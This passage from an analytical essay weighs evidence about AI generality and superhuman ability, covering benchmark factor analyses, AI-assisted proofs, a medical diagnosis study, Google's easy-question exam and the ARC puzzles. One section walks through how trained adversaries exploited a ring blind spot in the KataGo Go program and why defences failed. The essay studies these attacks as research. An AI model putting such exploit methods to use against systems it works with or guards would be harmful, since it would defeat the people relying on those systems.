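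The second component in Epoch AI's data is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so the group called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its gains there didn't fully carry over to mathematics. However, the component was borderline significant, and the mathematical weakness didn't last, since Claude later helped Alpöge with the Riemann proof.

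A better test would use an unusual task that developers hadn't trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

### A perfect correlation with an uneven profile

A perfect general factor wouldn't make a model equally good at everything. Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a vision test, and are scored in human standard deviations above or below the human average.

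| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Each step up in mathematics comes with an equal step up in vision, so the correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all of the variation. But every model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision. If human scores are normally distributed, model C beats about 98% of people at mathematics and 16% at vision.

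The analysis misses this gap because it first subtracts the models' average score on each test, which is 1 in mathematics and −2 in vision. Both columns then contain the same values: −1, 0 and 1. The analysis also doesn't use human scores, even though jaggedness is a comparison with people.

Models with fairly even abilities can also have negatively correlated scores. If three models scored 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in mathematics and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in vision, the correlation would be −1, although no model's two scores would differ by more than 0.2. So even if Krakauer's general factor did weaken in 2024, that wouldn't show that models had become more jagged.

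Correlations between test scores are more informative about a person's profile than about an AI model's, because test-makers set the average person's score to the same value on every test. Someone far above average in mathematics is therefore likely to be above the human average in vision too. Test-makers don't fix the average AI model's score this way, so it may be far above people's scores on one test and far below them on another.

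Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave 10 models three tests adapted from psychology, including one in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on this test when it saw the boxes only as pictures and 0.99 when it also had a text description. Several other models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even with a full record of their moves. Eleven people who also had a record of their moves averaged 0.98 across all versions.

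Across the ten models, average scores on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, so the generally stronger models tended to do better on the new tests too. But most models did not have trouble in the same places as people. For eight of the ten, the versions people found harder were no harder for the model, or were easier.

The choice of tests also affects how general the factor looks. One of the three new tests, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Krakauer's five benchmarks were all text, and Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had a score on it. These large general factors are therefore very little evidence of whether a model that is good at mathematics can count the mugs in a picture.

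### What "general" means in "general factor"

Ilić and Gignac report a proposal to define AGI as the positive manifold instead of a level of ability. The reasoning is that psychologists find general intelligence in people at every level of ability. Krakauer likewise says that AI models show general intelligence in the strict psychometric sense. On this definition, a group of very weak models could have AGI if their scores on different tests were positively correlated.

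The definition is consistent, but it doesn't describe any single system, because a correlation can only be calculated across several test-takers. If only one AI model remained, there would be no general factor to measure, even though that model could still do everything it could before.

A strong factor does justify ranking models by a single score and using one ability to predict another. In the invented example, a fourth model that scored 3 in mathematics should score about 0 in vision. We can predict this only because the earlier models were tested on both abilities. Someone who knew only the mathematics score and assumed the two abilities were equal would overestimate the vision score by about three standard deviations.

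*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality that can be calculated for a single system. A tester arranges tasks by difficulty and records how often the system succeeds at each level. A general system succeeds at nearly every task up to some level and very few beyond it, while a specialised one succeeds at tasks scattered across the range. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) adopts the same approach because a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average score as one that fails only the hardest.

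How general a model looks depends on whether tasks are ranked by how hard humans find them or by how often AI models fail them. A model that can prove theorems but can't count mugs looks less general on the human scale, because it passes hard tasks and fails easy ones. On the AI scale, counting mugs may rank as a hard task, and the same model would then look more general.

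## Results beyond what human experts had achieved

A model can't score above full marks, so most tests can't measure how far its best abilities exceed those of people. Contests with experts and solutions to previously unsolved problems provide better evidence. People call AI "superhuman" on either basis, and they can mean that a system does better than typical experts under the same conditions, that it does better than the best individual, or that it has solved something nobody had solved before.

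A new proof does not by itself show superhuman ability, because every new theorem is something that nobody had proved before. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, after it had been open for more than 350 years, and nobody concluded that he was superhuman. An AI proof is evidence of superhuman ability mainly if many strong mathematicians had tried the problem, or if the system produced the proof unusually fast or along with many others.

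### Microsoft's diagnostic study

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. According to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. Some of the cases were very hard ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and others were more typical emergency cases.

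King and Nori (2025) described an earlier version of the test in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. That version used 304 cases from the same journal and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

| Test | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases | Up to 85% | 20% |
| 2026, very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% |
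| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The Stack asked whether the 2025 system was good only at rare diagnoses. The emergency cases are partial evidence that it was not. The physicians did better on these cases than on the journal cases and the system did slightly worse, but the system still scored 33 points higher.

The physicians were generalists, who would normally send many patients like those in the journal to a specialist. Their average score doesn't show whether the best of them beat the system. The journal publishes its cases, so the underlying models may have seen some of them in training. The patients were simulated, so the study didn't test hands-on examination. The study is therefore good evidence that the system beats typical generalists at diagnosing cases from information it can request, but it isn't evidence about the best specialists or about treating real patients.

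MAI-DxO is only partly specialised, since the models it directs are general-purpose. In 2025 they included OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, according to *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Chess and Go programs

Games make it easy to test whether a program is better than the best person, because the two can play each other. Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won more clearly, beating Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none in 2017. Later chess and Go programs were much stronger.

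The label "narrow AI" fits these programs well. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, but it needed a separately trained network for each game. Researchers later found strange strategies that defeat strong Go programs, even ones that play better than the best person.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called the first of the big mathematical results of 2026 "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. The comparison conveys how the news felt to mathematicians, but a match shows which of two players was stronger over several games, while a proof shows only that a system solved one problem once, perhaps with help.

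### The Navier–Stokes equations

The result Buckmaster had in mind concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, meaning that the speed the equations predict grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing them at that point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

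OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proves that a singularity can develop in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. The force has to remain smooth throughout, because an infinitely strong push would make the problem trivial. The proof therefore requires terms in the equations that grow without limit to cancel almost exactly.

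OpenAI used an unreleased model more capable than its GPT-6 Astra. The company ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message others in their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They took about 88 hours from the launch of the first agents and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write.

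OpenAI's staff gave the agents a good deal of direction. They began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. These decisions determined where the agents searched, but the ideas staff passed on came from the agents' work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges in its own paper that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

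GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to OpenAI's written one. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean version is a proof in its own right, but that doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

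On 20 November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that a singularity can develop even with no external force. They used AI heavily, and the proof was also checked in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof uses an approach experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

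### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line.

AI produced two partial results before the full proof. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis. The attempt still raised the proportion of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October OpenAI released a proof that the outer eighth of the strip on either side contains no zeros. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges. Quanta Magazine's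 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had managed to unpack this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis involved much more human guidance than most of OpenAI's results. Torres cites a report that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, spent months working with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises an account in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have solved the problem alone.

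The checks were unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independently written programs checked its validity, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

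People still don't understand the proof well. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut it from about 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein is using three AI systems to write an explanation in the style of ordinary number theory. His 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the inequality to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright, and it takes some inputs from the Lean code. This limited understanding makes it harder to tell which ideas were new and who or what supplied them, though it doesn't weaken the result.

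### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. MRI scanners and mobile phones use a fast method from 1965 that takes about N log N steps for N samples. One way to compare methods is to write the number of steps as

N × (log N)^c

so the 1965 method has c = 1. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method with a value of c very slightly below 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives it as 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", and says that it broke a barrier dating from the 1960s.

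OpenAI settled the question on 24 November. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the new theorem applies to linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two numbers by constants and adds the results. For these circuits, methods exist with c as close to ½ as desired, but no method can do better than ½. Earlier proofs of a minimum number of steps had to restrict the constants or the circuit's structure, but this one doesn't.

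The practical gain is small. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect version would be only four or five times faster. The theorem also leaves out the time a computer spends moving data, which is much of the total in practice.

OpenAI released a Lean proof of the main theorem. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt and rechecked it on a single Apple computer. To test the procedure, Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from ½ to ⅓, and the check correctly rejected the altered version.

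It is harder to tell how much people guided this work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October method, along with hundreds of other results, to an internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues put the average computing time at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. The result that cleared part of the Riemann strip didn't come from the standard procedure, so the most famous problems seem to have needed far more computing power or human guidance than the typical problem.

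### Whether AI is better than the best mathematicians

David Harvey helped invent the fastest previous method for multiplying very large whole numbers. It takes about n log n steps for numbers of n binary digits, and most experts thought nothing faster was possible. OpenAI's October release included a faster method. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) says he spent two weeks on the paper describing the new method and understood only a small part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 could answer detailed questions about the paper after a few minutes. Harvey concluded that there is now an automated system that solves hard mathematical problems "far better than any human".

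The claim that the model is better than the best individual mathematician has stronger support from the October release than from any one famous proof. The release contains results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. No mathematician has solved close to that many important problems in a lifetime, let alone at three hours each. A fair contest would still be hard to arrange, because the model can draw on far more of the published literature than a person can read. But the contest doesn't need to be fair to show which of the two is more likely to solve a given open problem.

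Harvey's claim covers only problem solving, and AI looks weaker at other parts of mathematical research. Aaronson quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, on a paper proving a conjecture she had worked on for years. She found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. Harvey had similar trouble with the multiplication paper but wondered whether the fault lay with human readers, since Claude seemed to find it perfectly clear. But a paper written for people is badly explained if leading experts can't follow it.

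### Failures, breadth and the choice of problems

A celebrated proof shows what a system can do at its best, but not how many other problems it failed to solve. OpenAI's October release is unusual because the number of attempts is known. Leech and colleagues report that the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. In the first few days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

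The failure rate was above 90%, but these were all problems that people had also failed to solve. A high failure rate does little harm in mathematics when a program can check the answers, because researchers can discard the failed attempts. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, though, so people had to check many of them another way. MAI-DxO was wrong in about one in six of the very hard cases and one in five of the more typical ones. No program can check diagnoses in this way, so a doctor who relied on MAI-DxO would have no automatic way to find its errors.

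The breadth of this ability is also uncertain. It clearly extends well beyond one kind of mathematical problem, but all the problems had precise statements and answers that experts or computers could check. Checkable answers are useful for training, which may help explain why the models are so strong here. Success on such problems is weak evidence of ability in work where people disagree on what counts as a good answer.

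People chose the problems as well. OpenAI's staff picked Navier–Stokes after a rumour, and Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a partial exception. While working on how fast a computer can multiply matrices, an OpenAI model proved that a certain kind of circuit needs more than a fixed number of steps per item to check whether a list contains duplicates. Nobody had asked for this proof, and it was the first result of its kind. But the model proved it as a step towards an assigned goal, and two outside mathematicians noticed its importance. The result is better evidence that the model can find useful intermediate steps than that it can choose which questions are worth asking.

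The systems behind these proofs are less narrow than chess programs, although using 10,000 agents to work on one equation is a specialised arrangement. Claude is a general assistant, and it also explained Harvey's own subject to him. OpenAI describes its unreleased model as a frontier model that did exceptionally well on its benchmarks "including mathematics", which suggests it too has broader uses.

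## Tests built to find simple failures

A famous proof shows AI at its best, while these tests are built to find the easiest tasks that a strong system still gets wrong. Some researchers collect simple questions that models have already missed, some change a question in a way that shouldn't matter, and some train an opponent to find a weakness. The failures they find are real, but interpreting them requires knowing how hard the researchers had to look.

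### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

The exam's name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge. Kelly and colleagues instead started with posts on X and Reddit in which people shared elementary mistakes made by newly released models. The mistakes were in logic, vision, simple arithmetic and counting, following instructions, and handling questions with a false premise. The researchers tried out 500 questions of these kinds and found that many tested several skills at once, so they divided the material into 23 narrower abilities and wrote new questions for each.

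At least one model on a panel of five had to get each new question wrong, and the question also had to meet what Kelly and colleagues call "virality criteria". The question and the mistake had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to answer without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd. The exam therefore consists of questions that produce the sort of mistake people like to share online.

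321 questions met these conditions, and 136 made it into the exam. Each of these starter questions has three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic, which gives 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. At least three out of four people answered each starter question correctly (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Of the prompts, 316 come with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One image shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. Google has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

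The researchers gave the exam to 18 models, which couldn't search the web or run code. They gave each model every prompt six times.

### Success once and success every time

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8%. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

The exam's main measure is much stricter. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average. Astra passed 92.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%, while Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, passed 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models passed only 18.6%, although it could solve almost every family at least once. No model passed every family, as Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade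 rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) emphasised.

A model's success rate inevitably drops somewhat when it has to be right many times in a row. If it is right with probability p each time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of n correct answers in a row is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per answer | Chance of 4 in a row | Chance of 16 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 44% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
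| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

The leading models are right about 97% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would pass about 61% of families. They passed 85.8%, roughly what independent mistakes would give for a model with 99% accuracy. Their mistakes must therefore cluster, with a leading model getting most families right every time and giving inconsistent answers on a few.

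Astra's scores give a rough idea of how inconsistent its answers are. It answers 2.2% of prompts wrongly and fails 7.6% of families. If all the wrong answers are in the failed families, it gets about 29% of the prompts in them wrong. A person whose prompts fell in one of those families would find Astra far less reliable than its average suggests.

Clustering also limits the benefit of asking the model the same question three times and taking the majority answer. If a 2.2% error rate were spread evenly over all questions, two or more of the three answers would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. In a family of questions with a 29% error rate, a majority would be wrong about 20% of the time.

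Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps, because errors compound. This holds if every step must succeed and mistakes can't be corrected. The chance of finishing without an error drops below half at 17 steps with 96% accuracy, and at 35 steps with 98%. In real tasks, the model can often correct its mistakes because there is a sign that something is wrong, such as a program crashing. Miscounting the mugs in a picture gives no such sign, so the error may pass unnoticed into the next step.

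### An exam made of known failures

Because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, these percentages don't estimate how often a model gets an easy question wrong in ordinary use. A model with a 3% error rate on the exam could have a much lower rate on easy questions in general, and it could have a higher rate on everyday requests that are longer or vaguer than anything in the exam.

Selection has a less obvious effect too. With five models and four tries each, a question had 20 chances to produce an error. Suppose that every model would get a certain question right 99% of the time. The chance of at least one error in 20 answers is

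1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

So about one in five such questions would qualify, mostly through bad luck, and the models would usually answer them correctly when tested again. This may partly explain why models score as high as 97% on a single try at an exam made entirely of known failures. Another reason is that the researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026 and later tested several models that were newer than those on the panel.

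The panel could also have affected the ranking. It had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a new model shares some of its predecessors' weaknesses, the questions may be slightly harder for new models from the companies with more models on the panel. This is a reason to give little weight to a gap of a few points between companies.

The human results are more surprising. Faisal reports that the people who checked the starter questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best five models' 96 to 98%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models' scores also include the variants. But selection should have helped the people, because a starter question stayed in the exam only if most of them got it right and at least one model got it wrong.

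So the exam shows that the best models are inconsistent on easy questions, but not that they are worse than people, who may be inconsistent too. If mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person who counts four mugs correctly once will rarely get a different number on the next try. Many of the human errors may have come from haste or from an ambiguous question. A fair comparison would require the same people to answer all four variants on several occasions, far enough apart to forget their earlier answers.

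Google plans to keep the exam difficult. Until 15 December it is running a contest, with prizes worth $50,000, for people who find everyday questions that current models get wrong. It expects the winning questions to help shape future versions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the exam a poor record of progress. If each new version consists of whatever the latest models can't do, scores could stay flat for years while the models get much better. To measure progress, researchers have to give old and new models the same questions.

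### Mistakes in seeing

Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounts for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. These figures are high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include images, but visual errors are still about twice as common per image prompt as all other errors are per text prompt.

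Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A model that reasons longer about a word puzzle can notice a mistake and go back. But if it has detected only three of the four mugs in a picture, reasoning longer won't reveal the fourth. The difference suggests that many of the image errors happen when the model takes in the picture, before it starts to reason.

Analog clocks are a simple example. A model can explain how to read a clock, but to read one it has to judge the directions of two hands, the kind of judgement that causes the most errors in Google's exam. ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026), an account of the AI Index that Stanford University published in April, says that AI reads a photographed clock correctly about half the time. A random guess would be right about once in 720 tries, because a clock face has 720 different readings to the nearest minute, so the report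 is wrong to add that a coin flip would do as well. Fifty per cent is strong evidence that the models can read clocks to some extent, though not reliably.

A model that averages 50% on reading clocks could be reading half of the clocks correctly every time, or each clock correctly half the time. The first would be a gap in its abilities, perhaps with unusual dials. If the model is instead unreliable, testing it repeatedly on the same clock would show that.

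The figure may already be out of date as well. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) describes a test, tracked by Epoch AI, that asks models to find the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled IKEA furniture. The best model scored 28% in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% by September 2026. That task also depends on positions and directions, such as a bracket facing the wrong way. The improvement shows that a visual weakness can shrink a great deal in ten months, though it doesn't show that clocks are now easy for AI.

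### Changes that shouldn't matter

Another way to look for simple failures is to take a question that a model can answer and change something that has no bearing on the answer. In 2024 researchers at Apple did this with school arithmetic problems. The Yale Review gives an example about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The size of the fruit is irrelevant, so the answer is still

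44 + 58 + 2 × 44 = 190

A model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. All the models in Apple's experiments did substantially worse when the problems had irrelevant details added.

This design has an advantage over collecting mistakes because the original question serves as a control. A model that solves the plain version but fails the altered one can add and double. It may have learned that every number in a school problem goes into the calculation, which is nearly always true in textbooks. If so, a high score on the usual benchmark reflects how people write arithmetic problems as well as skill at arithmetic.

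Memorisation is another possible cause, since a model that has partly memorised a problem may have trouble when the problem changes. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming questions published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier questions. A third possibility is that the model relies on a clue that people would ignore. In 2018 researchers described a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. Removing the ruler could therefore change the network's classification of the same lesion.

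Apple's 2024 result doesn't describe the models of late 2026. The variants in Humanity's First Exam are a closer test of those models, since they also keep the logic of a question and change its surface. Astra made no errors in 92.4% of the families, so harmless changes evidently don't have the drastic effect on it that Apple found. But rewording a question or moving its objects around is a different kind of change from adding a misleading fact, so the two tests aren't equivalent. The family score also doesn't separate failures caused by the variants from failures that would have happened on a second try at the same prompt.

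A human control group would help here too. Pupils also learn that the numbers in a problem are there for a reason, and some would probably subtract the small kiwis. The test shows that a model's skill depends on the form of the question, but only a comparison with people can show whether models are more sensitive to form than people are.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

The best-known deliberate attempt to find a weakness involved KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it. Before each move, KataGo can search through possible continuations, and the researchers measure this search in "visits". With no search, it was about as good as one of the hundred best players in Europe. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

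Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this one, which the researchers call the adversary, learned by repeatedly playing fixed copies of KataGo. It started from random play against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It couldn't see KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's response to any position and use that to plan its moves.

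The first successful adversary won on what was almost a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. It then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result was still open, and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo responds to the threat. The adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search, 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

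The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single ranking of players can account for all of these results. The same strategy also beats other superhuman programs that the adversary was not trained against.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the method from the adversary and used it to consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. One of these experts was Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player.

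### Attempts to defend the Go programs

Once the weakness was public, it seemed easy to repair, because human players can explain the trick to a novice in a few minutes and Go has none of the ambiguity of language or photographs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already started the simplest defence in December 2022, by making the program practise from positions with the dangerous rings. The updated KataGo defended well against the original adversary. But after more training, a new version of the adversary used a larger, longer ring to beat the May 2024 KataGo in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which KataGo couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of its games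 against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, where KataGo still plays at a superhuman level.

The researchers then ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary from outside the arms race won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo.

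For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. The new program reached professional level but was also vulnerable to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistake.

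The defences meant that attacks required more computation, especially when KataGo searched deeply. But KataGo didn't learn to recognise endangered rings in general. Small changes in a ring's shape or contents, which a human would hardly notice, were enough to fool it again. These results are from 2024 and don't show that a better defence is impossible.

This is a much more thorough search for failure than Google's exam. The Go researchers used large amounts of computing power to make one program lose. Their win rates are a good guide to what can happen when someone has a motive to find a trick like this, as an attacker would with an AI that guards a bank's computers. They don't show how well KataGo does against an opponent who doesn't know the trick.

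### Whether simple failures rule out superintelligence

One reply is that all these failures count against AI's reliability but not its intelligence. This is right for some tasks. For example, OpenAI's model is extremely good at open mathematical problems even though most of its attempts fail.

The reply doesn't work for easy tasks such as counting four mugs, because the only way to be better at them is to be more reliable. If people get a question right 90.8% of the time, a machine has to make far fewer mistakes to be far better. On the questions in Humanity's First Exam, the leading models seem to be somewhat more accurate than people on a single try, but hardly by the margin that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. That counts against calling them superintelligent unless counting and judging positions are trivial enough to be exceptions, and Good's stricter definition allows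 no exceptions.

KataGo only plays Go, so it isn't a candidate for superintelligence, but its losses show that "superhuman" is ambiguous even within one field. KataGo was still superhuman in typical strength after the adversary beat it, but once people learned the trick, it was no longer superhuman in the sense that no person could win against it. Tseng and colleagues propose a useful intermediate requirement, that a program should never lose through a blunder a human wouldn't make, and KataGo didn't meet that either.

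People have blind spots too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's comparison with optical illusions is a fair warning against treating any bizarre error as proof of stupidity. The comparison fits very well in one respect. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has explained the illusion. Similarly, the models still misread images when they had more time to reason, and KataGo still lost rings after practising against the trick.

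Unlike KataGo, people can correct for such a failure once they know about it. Someone who knows about the illusion can trust a ruler over their impression, and a novice who has heard about the ring can defend against it in the next game. No human player would lose a thousand games in a row to the same trick without changing something. KataGo could not learn during a match, and the copy that the adversary trained against stayed the same through every defeat.

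The researchers tested the language models in Google's exam without tools. A system that could enlarge the photograph and mark each mug as it counted might do much better, as a person does by pointing at each one. If it used those tools when it needed them, its miscounts at a glance would be a blind spot much like ours. If it had the tools but still gave a wrong number at a glance, it would also be poor at judging when not to trust what it sees.

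## Successive models on the ARC puzzle tests

Google's exam shows where the models of late 2026 are weak, but one round of testing can't show whether a weakness will last. The ARC puzzles are better for that, because they have come out in three versions since 2019 and successive models have attempted each one.

### What the puzzles demand

The puzzles are based on Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Enough practice or built-in knowledge can also produce skill, so a test of intelligence in this sense needs tasks that nobody could have practised.

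Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule changes the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that people pick up without schooling, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps. Its designers also wanted fewer puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force, trying huge numbers of possible rules until one fits (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

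ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells and has a handful of controls, but must find out what the controls do and how to win by trying things, without instructions. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the private games as harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests.

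The score for a game depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is
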